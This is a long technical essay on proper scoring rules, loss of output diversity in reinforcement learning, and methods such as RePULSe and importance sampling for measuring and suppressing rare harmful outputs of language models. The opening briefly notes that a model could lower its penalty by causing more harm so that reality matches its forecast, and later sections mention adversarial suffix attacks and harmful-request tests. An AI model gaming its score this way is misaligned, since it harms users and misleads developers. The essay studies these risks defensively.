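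They also propose scores that estimate only the difference between the forecast and the true distribution. For a harm rate, two independent runs with outcomes $y$ and $y'$ are enough, because the expected value of $(q-y)(q-y')$ is $(q-p)^2$. The term $p(1-p)$ disappears, so an accurate forecaster gains nothing from changing the harm rate. But a model that forecasts a harm rate of 10% when its actual rate is 2% can lower its penalty by doing more harm, so the developer still has to block the gradient through its behavior.

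*Joint Scoring Rules* proposes a competition between forecasters in which one's gain is the other's loss. With squared error, the difference between the expected scores of two forecasters is

$$(q_1-p)^2 - (q_2-p)^2,$$

and the term $p(1-p)$ cancels here as well. When both forecasts agree, neither forecaster benefits from changing the outcome. When they differ, each benefits if the outcome moves toward its own forecast and away from its competitor's.

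## Whole distributions, typical outputs and the most likely output

A forecaster can report the probability of every possible output, as a language model does, instead of a single feature. If those probabilities are right, anyone can compute the mean cost, the tail average, the upper endpoint or the mode from them. But a model's average score can be close to the best possible even when its probabilities for rare catastrophes are badly wrong.

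### Cross-entropy recovers the whole distribution

When a model reports the distribution $q$ and the true distribution is $p$, its expected log loss is the *cross-entropy*, which splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{o \sim p}[-\log q(o)] = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_o p(o)\log p(o).$$

The entropy $H(p)$ does not depend on the report. To show that the KL divergence is never negative, use the fact that $\log x \le x - 1$, with equality only at $x = 1$. Summing over the outputs that $p$ can produce,

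$$-\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_o p(o) \log\frac{q(o)}{p(o)} \le \sum_o \big(q(o) - p(o)\big) \le 0.$$

Both sides are equal only when $q = p$. Cross-entropy is therefore *strictly proper*, meaning that only reporting the true distribution gives the lowest expected score. For the toy agent, that score is 0.3576 nats (a nat is the unit of information when using natural logarithms).

The same holds for long texts, because the log loss of a response is the sum of the log losses of its tokens, each given the actual tokens before it. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) use this decomposition in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* to describe both pretraining and supervised fine-tuning (further training on example responses) as minimizing the KL divergence from the data to the model.

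An ideal imitator thus recovers even the upper endpoint, which no score elicits. This is consistent with the impossibility theorems, because the imitator reports a number for nearly every possible output, which is far more than a short list of features.

Finite data weaken the guarantee. The distribution that minimizes the average log loss on a dataset is the dataset's own distribution, which gives no probability to any text outside it. If each prompt appears once with one response, the loss is lowest when the model gives that response a probability of 1, even if many other responses would be good. Developers rely on the model to generalize before it reaches that minimum.

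### Nearly equal scores, very different tails

Take the version of the toy agent that never deletes the database, and two models that imitate it. One is perfect. The other deletes the database in a fraction $\lambda$ of runs and otherwise behaves exactly like the agent. Every output that the agent can produce then has the probability $(1-\lambda)p(o)$ under the flawed model, so the extra log loss is

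$$-\log(1-\lambda) \approx \lambda.$$

When $\lambda$ is one in a million, the flawed model's expected loss is 0.000001 nats per response higher, while its upper endpoint is 10,000 instead of 10.

No realistic test would reveal this difference. The agent's log loss varies from run to run with a standard deviation of about 0.78 nats, so even an analyst who knew the agent's exact entropy would need about 600 billion runs to reduce the standard error of the average loss to 0.000001 nats. Real language models are also much further from the ideal loss. A model that is 0.01 nats per token above the ideal is 5 nats above it over a 500-token response, which is five million times as much as the catastrophe adds.

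Brehmer and Strokorb prove that every proper score has this weakness. Write $\bar S(q,p)$ for the expected score of the report $q$ when the truth is $p$. Let $f$ be a distribution with a higher upper endpoint than $p$, and let $q_\lambda = (1-\lambda)p + \lambda f$. Expected scores average over mixtures, so

$$(1-\lambda)\,\bar S(q_\lambda, p) = \bar S(q_\lambda, q_\lambda) - \lambda\, \bar S(q_\lambda, f).$$

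Under a proper score, no report beats the truth. Replacing $\bar S(q_\lambda, q_\lambda)$ by $\bar S(p, q_\lambda)$ can therefore only raise the right-hand side, and so can replacing $\bar S(q_\lambda, f)$ by $\bar S(f, f)$. Rearranging gives

$$\bar S(q_\lambda, p) - \bar S(p,p) \le \frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}\big(\bar S(p,f) - \bar S(f,f)\big).$$

As $\lambda$ shrinks, the difference in scores goes to zero, but the upper endpoint of $q_\lambda$ stays as high as that of $f$. The same is true of any other max-functional. The proof requires finite expected scores, so it does not cover log loss when $f$ produces outputs that $p$ rules out, but the direct calculation above does.

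Giving the tail more weight does not solve the problem. Brehmer and Strokorb's theorem extends a result by Maxime Taillardat and colleagues about the continuous ranked probability score, which compares the reported probability of exceeding each threshold with what happened. Forecasters sometimes weight this score toward high thresholds. Without weights, the two imitators' scores differ by about $10^{-8}$. A weight of a million on thresholds above 10 raises the difference to 0.01, but if the catastrophe is a thousand times rarer, the difference falls back to $10^{-8}$.

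A model with a nearly perfect log loss must get the rates of common harms nearly right. By Pinsker's inequality, if a model is within $\delta$ nats of the minimum, its probability for any event is off by at most $\sqrt{\delta/2}$. For $\delta = 0.000001$ that is 0.07 percentage points, which is small compared with a harm rate of 5% but about 700 times a harm rate of one in a million.

Log loss also treats omissions and additions differently. The loss is infinite if a model gives zero probability to something in the data. If the model gives probability to outputs the data never contain, the loss rises only because less probability is left for the outputs in the data. Imitation therefore pushes a model to cover everything people write but does much less to keep it from producing anything else.

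### Typical outputs and the mode

If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 flips is all heads, because heads is the more likely result of each flip. Even so, that sequence is so improbable that almost certainly nobody will ever see it.

| Sequences | Probability of each | Number of sequences | Total probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| All heads | $6.5 \times 10^{-23}$ | 1 | $6.5 \times 10^{-23}$ |
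| Exactly 60 heads | $5.9 \times 10^{-30}$ | $1.4 \times 10^{28}$ | 0.081 |

Each sequence with 60 heads is about 11 million times less likely than all heads, but there are so many such sequences that together they make up 8% of samples. About 97% of samples have between 50 and 70 heads.

Log-probabilities show the same thing. The coin's entropy is 0.673 nats per flip, so sequences have an average log-probability of $-67.3$, with a standard deviation of about 2. Sampled sequences are typical in the sense that their log-probabilities are nearly always within a few standard deviations of this average. The most likely sequence, all heads, has a log-probability of $-51.1$, about eight standard deviations above it. The number of standard deviations grows with sequence length, because the difference in log-probability grows in proportion to the number of flips and the standard deviation only with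 its square root.

Text works in much the same way, although tokens depend on one another. Sampling from a good imitator produces typical text, while searching for the most probable text may produce something that hardly ever appears in the data. In 2019, Felix Stahlberg and Bill Byrne found that a translation model's most probable output was the empty string for more than half of their test sentences. If a 20-word translation has an average probability of 0.6 per word, the whole translation has a probability of about 0.00004. If the model stops immediately once in 10,000 attempts, the empty string is more probable than any such translation. Around the same time, Ari Holtzman and colleagues found that searching for highly probable continuations made the language model GPT-2 repeat itself, and they proposed top-p sampling instead.

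Greedy decoding, which chooses the most probable token at each step, may not find the most probable complete output. Suppose the first token is X with probability 0.6 and Y with probability 0.4. If ten equally likely continuations can follow X and only one can follow Y, the most probable output starts with Y and has a probability of 0.4. Greedy decoding chooses X and produces an output with a probability of 0.06.

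A safety test that checks only a model's most probable output can be badly misleading. If an agent takes 100 steps, with an independent 1% chance of error at each, its most probable run contains no errors, but 63% of its runs contain at least one.

### When a score can recover the mode

For discrete outputs, *zero-one loss* elicits the mode. It is 0 if the report matches the output and 1 if it does not, so a report $r$ has expected loss $1 - p(r)$, which is lowest at the most probable output. If several outputs tie for most probable, each is a correct report. According to Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler (2021), in *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?*, zero-one loss is essentially the only strictly consistent score for the mode of a discrete distribution.

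This loss fails for continuous quantities, where any exact value has probability zero and every report has an expected loss of 1. The mode is then the value where the density is highest. Claudio Heinrich proved in 2014 that no other loss works for the class of all densities. His proof uses densities with a tall peak so thin that samples almost never land in it. Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler note that the mode was the first feature with convex level sets that anyone had shown not to be elicitable.

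Because such densities arguably rarely occur in practice, Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler considered only continuous densities with a single peak, and found that the mode is still not elicitable. Their argument starts with a flat density on an interval that contains two points, $x_1$ and $x_2$. Tilting it slightly can put the peak at either point. A consistent score must give reporting $x_1$ a better expected score than reporting $x_2$ when the density peaks at $x_1$, and a worse one when it peaks at $x_2$. As both kinds of density approach the flat one, the two reports must have the same expected score under the flat density. This holds for every interval that contains both points, and comparing different intervals shows that the two reports have the same score at almost every outcome. The score then does not depend on the report, so it cannot elicit anything.

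Dearborn and Frongillo (2018), in *On the Indirect Elicitability of the Mode and Modal Interval*, prove that no finite list of identifiable reports determines the mode, even for mixtures of bell curves. In their simplest case, the density has separate bumps of nearly equal height, and there are more bumps than reports. The identification equations are linear in the heights, and there are too few of them to determine every height, so the heights can change in a way that makes a different bump the tallest but leaves all the reports the same.

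A common substitute for the most likely output is the interval of a fixed width that contains the most probability. Its midpoint is elicitable with a loss that is 0 when the report is within half that width of the outcome and 1 otherwise, but it is hard to estimate. Dearborn and Frongillo describe a simulation by Heinrich that used a distribution with two peaks of different heights. For every width he tried, the estimate was nearer the taller peak in at most 438 of 1,000 trials, which is worse than random guessing between the peaks.

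Text is discrete, so none of these impossibility results apply to it. But the mode can still be hard to find from samples, because its probability can be tiny. For the 100 coin flips, an analyst would need about $10^{22}$ samples to see all heads even once. Until then, all heads would have the same average zero-one loss on the samples as any other unseen sequence. A developer with access to the model's token probabilities can calculate the probability of any text, but still has to find the most probable one among an enormous number of candidates.

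Short answers are different because thousands of differently worded responses can end in the same final answer. That answer may have a probability of 70%, and if so, a few dozen samples are enough to identify it as the most likely.

### Entropy and typicality

Deciding whether an output is typical requires comparing its log-probability with the entropy. Frongillo and Kash show that the entropy is as hard to elicit as the entire distribution, under the regularity conditions they use for other features. The reason is the same as for the variance and the mean. Mixing two different distributions with equal entropies gives a higher entropy, so any elicitable reports that determine the entropy must also determine the distribution.

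The entropy therefore requires three reports for the toy agent and about $10^{94}$ for texts of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. For continuous densities, it requires infinitely many.

An outside monitor that sees only a system's outputs therefore has no easy way to estimate the entropy. A language model computes its whole distribution one token at a time, so its developer can sample responses and average their log losses under the model to estimate its entropy. The developer can also use squared error to train a small network to predict the entropy for each prompt.

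The entropy of human text is harder to estimate. A model's log loss on such text is the entropy plus a KL divergence, so it can only overestimate the entropy, and nobody knows by how much. A passage may have unusually high loss only because the model predicts passages of that kind poorly.

A related quantity is much easier to elicit when each score uses two outputs. The probability that an agent gives the same output twice needs only one report, as the discussion of joint elicitation showed. Frongillo and Kash note that the logarithm of this probability gives the *Rényi entropy* of order two, another measure of how spread out a distribution is. For the toy agent, this entropy is 0.20 nats, compared with an ordinary entropy of 0.36. But two long responses almost never match exactly, so this method works only for short answers or for responses that someone has grouped by meaning.

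Typicality does not indicate whether an output is harmful. For example, one of the $10^{28}$ sequences with exactly 60 heads could encode a command that deletes a database, and it would have the same log-probability as all the others.

### Exact-match reward trains the modal answer

When developers reward a model only for matching a stored answer, the reward is zero-one loss with the sign reversed. Suppose the prompt leaves some uncertainty, and the stored answer is $a$ with probability $p(a)$. A policy that gives the answer $a$ with probability $\pi(a)$ has the expected reward

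$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,p(a),$$

which is highest when the policy always gives the most probable answer.

Suppose a patient's symptoms indicate a 50% probability of tuberculosis, 30% of pneumonia and 20% of bronchitis, and a model gets a reward of 1 for a correct diagnosis and 0 for a wrong one. A model that always answers "tuberculosis" gets an average reward of 0.5. A model that gives each diagnosis as often as it is correct gets only $0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38$, so training on this reward pushes it to stop mentioning pneumonia and bronchitis. Training with log loss on the same stored answers would have taught it all three probabilities.

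The reward with a Brier term that Damani and colleagues proposed recovers a little more of the distribution, because it also trains the model to state the probability of that answer. Frongillo and Kash prove that, for finitely many outcomes, the probability of the mode has an elicitation complexity of two under a slightly extended version of their conditions. This means that a loss function needs two reports to elicit it, which here are the answer and the confidence.

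In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) train a model to reason once and then list $K$ different answers, earning a point for each correct one. If only one answer is correct, the expected reward is the total probability of the answers on the list, so the best list contains the $K$ most probable answers. In another version, the model also states its confidence in each answer, and the average Brier score is subtracted from the reward.

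They trained Qwen3-8B to give three answers to each question in medical diagnosis (DDXPlus), trivia with some of the evidence removed (HotPotQA-Modified) and short programming tasks (MBPP). For comparison, they trained the same model to give one answer and sampled it three times. The table shows the versions without confidences.

| Task | Training | Correct answers per set of three | Accuracy of one answer | Tokens per set |
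|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | One answer | 0.62 | 50% | 1,191 |
| Diagnosis | Three answers | 0.79 | 42% | 677 |
| Trivia | One answer | 0.17 | 19% | 1,466 |
| Trivia | Three answers | 0.27 | 19% | 544 |
| Programming | One answer | 0.98 | 29% | 512 |
| Programming | Three answers | 1.35 | 49% | 235 |

The lists contain more correct answers on every task and use at most about half as many tokens. The trade-off on diagnosis is that the model's first answer is less accurate. Asking the single-answer model for three diagnoses, without training it to give lists, raised the average number of correct ones to 0.67, so the training accounts for most of the gain. When each model gave 30 answers, the one trained on lists produced about eight different diagnoses per patient, compared with four for the single-answer model.

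The confidences were well calibrated on diagnosis, where the expected calibration error for the top answer was 0.01. On trivia it was 0.31, much worse than the 0.13 of a model trained to give one answer with a confidence. Puri and colleagues found that the model's three confidences tended to add up to 1, although the correct answer was on the list less than 30% of the time. The Brier score penalizes this, but the model did not produce lower totals often enough to learn from the penalty.

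A list of the most probable answers is still only part of the distribution. A dangerous disease with a probability of 1% would be left off a list of three if three harmless ones were more likely. For that patient, a doctor would want a list that also weighted each disease by the harm of missing it, which this reward does not produce.

### Why training reduces diversity

Exact-match reward has to reduce diversity when only one answer is correct. But models also become less diverse when many responses earn the full reward, and researchers disagree about why.

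They often measure the loss with *Pass@k*, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. A model that solves each problem half the time has a Pass@1 of 50% and a Pass@10 of 99.9%. A model that always solves 60% of problems and never solves the rest has a higher Pass@1, at 60%, but its Pass@10 is also 60%.

Models lose some of their diversity before reinforcement learning. Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, fine-tuned small models on worked solutions to math problems. Pass@1 kept improving, while Pass@k for larger $k$ peaked early and then fell as the models converged on a single line of reasoning for each problem. This is consistent with cross-entropy being strictly proper, because after many passes over the same data, the model approaches the distribution of the dataset, which has few solutions for each problem, rather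 than the distribution of all good solutions. Averaging the parameters of an early and a late version of the model restored most of the lost diversity and also improved Pass@1.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) points out that in reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the best policy gives every output a nonzero probability if the reference model does, and concludes that the policy cannot collapse. Dang and colleagues analyze a simplified problem with several equally good answers and one bad one. Standard algorithms end up giving only one of the good answers unless there is a KL penalty, which keeps the good answers in their original proportions.

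However, a nonzero probability can be too small to matter. If two good responses have rewards of 1 and 0.9 and the KL penalty has a weight of 0.01, the best policy multiplies the odds in favor of the better one by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. In practice, the penalty has also often failed to preserve diversity. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) reports that Pass@k fell both in models trained with the usual penalty and in models trained without one. On unfamiliar tasks, the trained models solved only about 85% of the problems they could solve before training. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) found that a penalty preserved some diversity but lowered training accuracy.

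One explanation is the direction of the KL divergence. The usual penalty is the *reverse* KL divergence, which averages over the policy's outputs, while the *forward* KL divergence averages over the reference model's outputs. Suppose the reference model uses two styles of solution equally often, and training reduces one of them to one in a million. The reverse divergence is then 0.69 nats and hardly grows if that style becomes even rarer, whereas the forward divergence is 6.2 nats and keeps growing. In *The Choice of Divergence*, a model trained with a reverse penalty ended up using a single style, while one trained with a forward penalty kept several.

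*Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to the reward. It argues that GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, implicitly minimizes a reverse KL divergence to a target distribution that favors high rewards, and so amplifies the first good solution it finds. The paper's method, DMPO, samples a group of responses, gives each a target share that grows exponentially with its reward, and penalizes the model when the responses' relative probabilities differ from these shares. On hard optimization puzzles, DMPO scored 43.9% on a measure of solution quality, compared with 40.1% for GRPO. On puzzles with images, the scores were 43.1% and 38.4%.

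These gains are useful, but they do not show that the reverse divergence is the cause, partly because DMPO uses squared differences instead of a forward KL divergence. The forward and reverse divergences are both zero only when the policy equals the target, so a flexible enough model trained to the end would reach the same distribution with either. That target includes every solution tied for the highest reward. The direction of the divergence can matter only because real training uses limited samples and stops early.

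*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead attributes the collapse to maximizing the average reward. This is clearly right when rewards differ even slightly, because the average is highest when the model gives only the best response. When several responses tie for best, every mix of them has the same average reward, so something else must push the model toward one of them.

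Huang and colleagues argue that this push comes from accumulated sampling noise. They show that an ideal update with rewards of 0 and 1 leaves the proportions among correct responses unchanged, but each real update relies on a small sample. Suppose a model gives two correct answers equally often, and a noisy update shifts the split to 60/40, with each answer equally likely to be favored. Neither answer gains on average, but the entropy falls from 0.693 to 0.673 nats either way, and these losses add up over many updates.

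An experiment supports this account. Huang and colleagues predicted that noise would lower the entropy on average even when every sampled response received a reward of $-1$, and it did. This is hard to explain if diversity falls only because frequent responses get more reinforcement, since a constant reward of $-1$ pushes down whatever the model says most often and so would be expected to increase diversity. Their account also fits Dang and colleagues' result, in which chance decides which of several equally good answers survives. It seems the best explanation when answers are equally good, although small reward differences and a weak penalty probably cause much of the loss of diversity in other cases.

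Huang and colleagues also warn against reading every fall in entropy as a loss of good answers. If a model is correct with probability $\rho$, its entropy is

$$H = h(\rho) + \rho H^+ + (1-\rho) H^-,$$

where $H^+$ and $H^-$ are the entropies among correct and incorrect responses, and $h(\rho)$ is at most 0.69 nats. In their experiments $H^-$ was usually several times as large as $H^+$, since there are more ways to be wrong. With $H^+ = 20$ and $H^- = 60$, raising accuracy from 30% to 80% lowers the entropy from about 49 to 29 nats, even if the variety of correct responses stays exactly the same.

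A developer who switches from the usual reverse penalty to a forward penalty to keep a model creative would also keep far more of its harmful behavior. Under the reverse penalty with weight $\beta$, training can reduce the odds of a rare harmful output by a factor of $e^{\Delta/\beta}$, where $\Delta$ is again the gap between its reward and that of the acceptable outputs. Huang and colleagues' formula for the best policy under a forward penalty implies a factor of only about $1 + \Delta/\beta$. With $\Delta = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is about 22,000 under the reverse penalty and about 11 under the forward penalty.

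Huang and colleagues' own remedy, a conditional KL penalty, avoids this conflict. It penalizes the model only for changing the proportions among correct responses and does not restrict incorrect ones. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on math problems with each kind of penalty. At settings that preserved the variety of correct solutions about equally well, the conditional penalty gave consistently higher accuracy. A developer could also use it to preserve variety among acceptable outputs while making harmful ones as unlikely as the reward allows. This would require a reliable way to tell the two apart, which is much easier for math answers than for an agent's actions on a server.

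## When the harmful output is never sampled

Even a perfect judge of harm is useless in training if the model never produces a harmful output. This obstacle is separate from elicitability. The upper endpoint is not elicitable because no score has its minimum there, and more data would not change that. A harm rate is elicitable however small it is, but when harm is rare, a realistic dataset contains almost no information about the rate.

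### How little a rare harm changes the loss

Suppose an agent's true harm rate is one in a million and a monitor reports one in a billion. Under squared error, the expected penalty for this mistake is $(10^{-6} - 10^{-9})^2$, or about $10^{-12}$. Under log loss it is

$$10^{-6}\log\frac{10^{-6}}{10^{-9}} + (1-10^{-6})\log\frac{1-10^{-6}}{1-10^{-9}} \approx 5.9 \times 10^{-6} \text{ nats}.$$

For comparison, reporting 11% when the true rate is 10% adds $10^{-4}$ to the squared error and about 0.0005 nats to the log loss. If a network can fix only one of the two mistakes, fixing the one-point error therefore reduces squared error 100 million times as much as fixing the other, and log loss about 90 times as much.

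A short test will usually give the wrong monitor a better score. On each harmless run, the monitor that reports a one-in-a-billion chance of harmful output has a slightly lower log loss than the correct monitor, which reports one in a million. A single harmful run gives the correct monitor an advantage of 6.9 nats, enough to outweigh almost seven million harmless runs, but 99.9% of thousand-run tests contain no harmful run.

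Proper scores also differ in which mistakes they tolerate. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* compares estimators with a family of scores in which the penalty for reporting $r$ when the true rate is $p$ is

$$\int_p^r (t-p)\,t^{-s}\,dt.$$

A larger exponent $s$ gives more weight to errors in probabilities near zero. Squared error corresponds to $s = 0$ and the Itakura–Saito loss to $s = 2$. For small probabilities, log loss behaves like $s = 1$.

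| Score | Penalty for a report 1,000 times too high, relative to one 1,000 times too low |
|---|---|
| Squared error | 1,000,000 |
| Log loss | 168 |
| $s = 1.5$ | 1 |
| Itakura–Saito loss | 1/168 |

A developer who worries more about missed catastrophes than false alarms should prefer an exponent above 1.5. But with $s = 2$, a report of zero receives an infinite penalty, so *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* replaces $t^{-s}$ with $(t+\varepsilon)^{-s}$ for a tiny $\varepsilon$. With limited data, the choice of score can also change what a model learns. Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel (2026) found this in *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* when they fine-tuned forecasting models with different strictly proper scores.

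A test that produces no harmful output still puts an upper bound on the harm rate. If that rate is $p$, the chance that $n$ runs are all harmless is $(1-p)^n \approx e^{-np}$, which falls to 5% when $np$ is about 3. So after $n$ harmless runs, a developer can be 95% confident that the harm rate is below about $3/n$. For a thousand runs, the bound is 0.3%. If the toy agent deleted the database that often, its mean cost would be at least 30 instead of 0.2. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes three million harmless runs. The bound holds only for independent runs on the same mix of prompts.

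### Why policy-gradient training stalls

Policy-gradient algorithms sample outputs from the current policy and change the probability of each according to its cost. For a batch of $N$ outputs, the update has the direction

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big(b - c(o_i)\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(o_i),$$

where $b$ is a baseline, usually the average cost. If no run in the batch deletes the database, the sum has no term for that output.

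Zhao and colleagues note that the probability of a harmful output that is never sampled can still fall indirectly, because other outputs become more likely or because the model generalizes from similar outputs. Learning not to delete an employee's work might well make a real model less likely to delete a database. But the indirect effect can also raise the probability of the harmful output. If training eliminates B and C by lowering only their logits, the probability of D rises from 1 in a million to 1.1 in a million.

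Progress would slow even with exact gradients. Suppose a harmful output has probability $p$ and a loss $\Delta$ higher than that of every other output. Gradient descent on the logits lowers the harmful logit at a rate proportional to $p\Delta$, so $p$ falls at a rate proportional to $p^2\Delta$. Therefore $1/p$ grows linearly, and each tenfold reduction in $p$ takes ten times as many steps as the previous one. If going from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 takes a thousand steps, going on to 1 in a million takes about 1.1 million more.

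### RePULSe

Zhao and colleagues' method, RePULSe, keeps ordinary reinforcement learning and adds a second source of samples that consists mostly of bad outputs. It starts from a *target distribution* that favors costly outputs:

$$\sigma(o) \propto p_\theta(o)\,e^{\lambda c(o)}.$$

(Zhao and colleagues write this in terms of rewards.) The factor $p_\theta(o)$ keeps the search on outputs that the model might produce. For the toy agent with $\lambda = 0.001$, the probability of the database deletion is 2.2% under the target instead of one in a million. With $\lambda = 0.002$ it is 99.8%, so the method can be very sensitive to $\lambda$.

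Sampling directly from the target is infeasible because it would require adding up the weights of all possible outputs. Reweighting the model's own samples does not help, since they almost never include the deletion. RePULSe therefore trains a second language model, the *proposal* $q$, to imitate the target. The training minimizes the forward KL divergence, which heavily penalizes the proposal for missing any kind of bad output that the target includes. The target changes whenever the policy does, so RePULSe keeps training the proposal throughout the run.

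The proposal is only an approximation, and *importance weights* correct for the difference. The algorithm draws several outputs from $q$, gives each the weight

$$w(o) = \frac{p_\theta(o)\,e^{\lambda c(o)}}{q(o)},$$

and divides by the sum of the weights. Suppose $\lambda = 0.001$ and the proposal produces A in 80% of draws, B in 8%, C in 2% and D in 10%, which is far too often for D. In a sample with eight As, one B and one D, the single D makes up 10% of the outputs but only 2.1% of the total weight, close to its true share of the target.

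Finally, RePULSe lowers the log-probability of the weighted outputs. Its update follows the negative of

$$\mathbb{E}_{o \sim p_\theta}\big[(c(o)-b)\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(o)\big] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{o \sim \sigma}\big[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(o)\big],$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the added loss. When training adjusts the logits directly, the added loss lowers D's logit at the rate $\gamma(\sigma(D) - p_\theta(D))$. As long as D dominates the target, this rate hardly depends on how rare D is, so each tenfold reduction takes about the same number of steps. With $\lambda = 0.002$, this lasts until D's probability is around two in a billion.

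The added term is also the gradient of $\log \mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda c(o)}]$, which is $\lambda$ times the exponential cost. So with perfect sampling, RePULSe would minimize the mean cost plus a multiple of the exponential cost. A developer could write down this objective without RePULSe, but would rarely sample the outputs that contribute most to it.

In a first experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained the small model DistilGPT2 to complete "This man is a". They limited completions to two tokens so that they could calculate the exact probability of a list of bad words. Ordinary algorithms reduced this probability quickly at first and then barely at all. RePULSe kept reducing it to a much lower level, with nearly the same average reward.

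They then ran two larger experiments, each with 20,000 training prompts, some of them adversarial.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | SmolLM-135M-Instruct | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
| Reward model | Deberta-v3-large-v2 | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-1B |
| Maximum output length | 20 tokens | 100 tokens |
| Reward that counts as bad | Below −5 | Below −7 |
| Held-out prompts | 10,000 | 2,500 |
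| Outputs per prompt | 5 | 4 |
| Training runs per setting | 10 | 5 |

RePULSe gave a better trade-off between average reward and the rate of bad outputs than ordinary reinforcement learning, with or without extra penalties for low rewards. For the smaller model, the advantage appeared only at settings where bad outputs were rarest. RePULSe also did better than a version that reweighted the policy's own samples, so the learned proposal seems to matter. Every method drew the same total number of samples, so RePULSe made only half as many policy updates.

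Zhao and colleagues also attacked the models with an automated search for a ten-token suffix that provokes a bad answer. RePULSe appeared to lower the attack's success rate, but they tested only ten prompts.

These results are promising for moderately rare outputs but don't settle the one-in-a-million case. Even if none of the 50,000 test outputs from one of the smaller models had been bad, the upper bound on its rate of bad outputs would be 60 in a million. The test also identified bad outputs with the same reward model that guided training.

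RePULSe works best when ordinary training has nearly converged. With weaker KL penalties, models still had much to learn, and RePULSe fell far behind ordinary training that used the same number of samples. Zhao and colleagues expect bad outputs to be harder to find in models that start out well trained, because the proposal model then has few examples to learn from. Most developers who worry about one-in-a-million failures have models like this. The proposal model is also trained to be harmful, so a developer would have to keep it from leaking.

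### Estimating the probability of a rare output

Importance weights can also measure a harm rate without changing it. Let $h(o)$ be 1 if an output is harmful and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{o \sim p}[h(o)] = \mathbb{E}_{o \sim q}\!\left[\frac{p(o)}{q(o)}\,h(o)\right].$$

If a proposal deletes the database in 10% of runs, each deletion counts as only $10^{-6}/0.1 = 10^{-5}$ of a harmful run. A hundred runs contain about ten deletions, which gives an estimate of about one in a million. The proposal must give some probability to every harmful output the original model can produce, because the estimate leaves out any that the proposal rules out.

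*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* builds proposals by adding a vector to the model's internal activations to push it toward unsafe answers. It mixes in some of the original model's token probabilities so that the proposal can still produce any output the original model could. The resulting estimates matched those from plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

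The paper also shows how much sampling only one answer can miss. Its experiment gave five models 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, and sampled 10,000 answers to each.

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
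| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The automated judge could have mislabeled some of the answers counted as harmful in the last column. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, that alone would make 63% of requests appear to have a harmful answer. Importance sampling does not remove such errors.

The estimates also apply only to the exact wording of a request. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful response was about one in a million, but an ordinary paraphrase raised it to 19%.

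In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) use the original model to generate many answers in parallel, without a proposal. Their method pauses at intervals to sort the partial answers into groups. It copies answers from small groups, drops some from large ones, and adjusts the weights so that each group keeps its total weight. For example, if 5 of 100 partial answers look as if they could turn harmful, the method might continue 50 copies of these with a weight of 0.001 each and 50 of the others with 0.019 each. The estimate is unbiased however the groups are formed, but good groups make it more precise. Liu and colleagues sort by the model's internal activations early on and by a harm score later.

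They tested the method on toxic endings to a children's story. Plain sampling of about a million endings gave a rate of $1.24 \times 10^{-5}$, or only 13 toxic endings, so the standard error is about 28%. With 14,336 samples per run, their best version gave an average estimate of $1.29 \times 10^{-5}$ and was about twice as efficient as plain sampling. Estimates from single runs still varied by more than the rate itself. The main benefit was that only 3% of runs returned an estimate of zero, compared with an expected 84% for plain sampling.

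The method has a clearer advantage when the definition of harm changes after sampling. In another test, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold and reused the old samples. The true rate rose to $2.89 \times 10^{-4}$, and most versions of their method came within about 2% of it. Two proposal-based methods, including the one from *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, underestimated it by about 60% because their proposals had concentrated on the most toxic endings.

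Earlier work studied rare inputs instead of rare outputs. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) estimates how often a random input makes a particular token a small model's most probable output. It compares importance sampling, which searches for inputs that trigger the token, with methods that fit a distribution to the model's activations and extrapolate. Averaged over eight kinds of input, the importance-sampling methods had Itakura–Saito losses of 2.2 to 3.3, compared with 3.8 to 4.9 for the best extrapolation method.

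That comparison adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which a developer would not have. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* repeated the comparison without the adjustment, for probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. Importance sampling often found no triggering input and returned zero, while the extrapolation method tended to overestimate the probability.

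The paper's method splits a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, a one-in-a-million event can be split into six successive steps, each with a probability of 10%. The method was more accurate than the older extrapolation method under scores that penalize overestimates and underestimates equally, but less accurate under the Itakura–Saito loss, which penalizes overestimates less. The method assumes that the activations follow a particular heavy-tailed distribution, and some estimates were far too low where the real tail differed.

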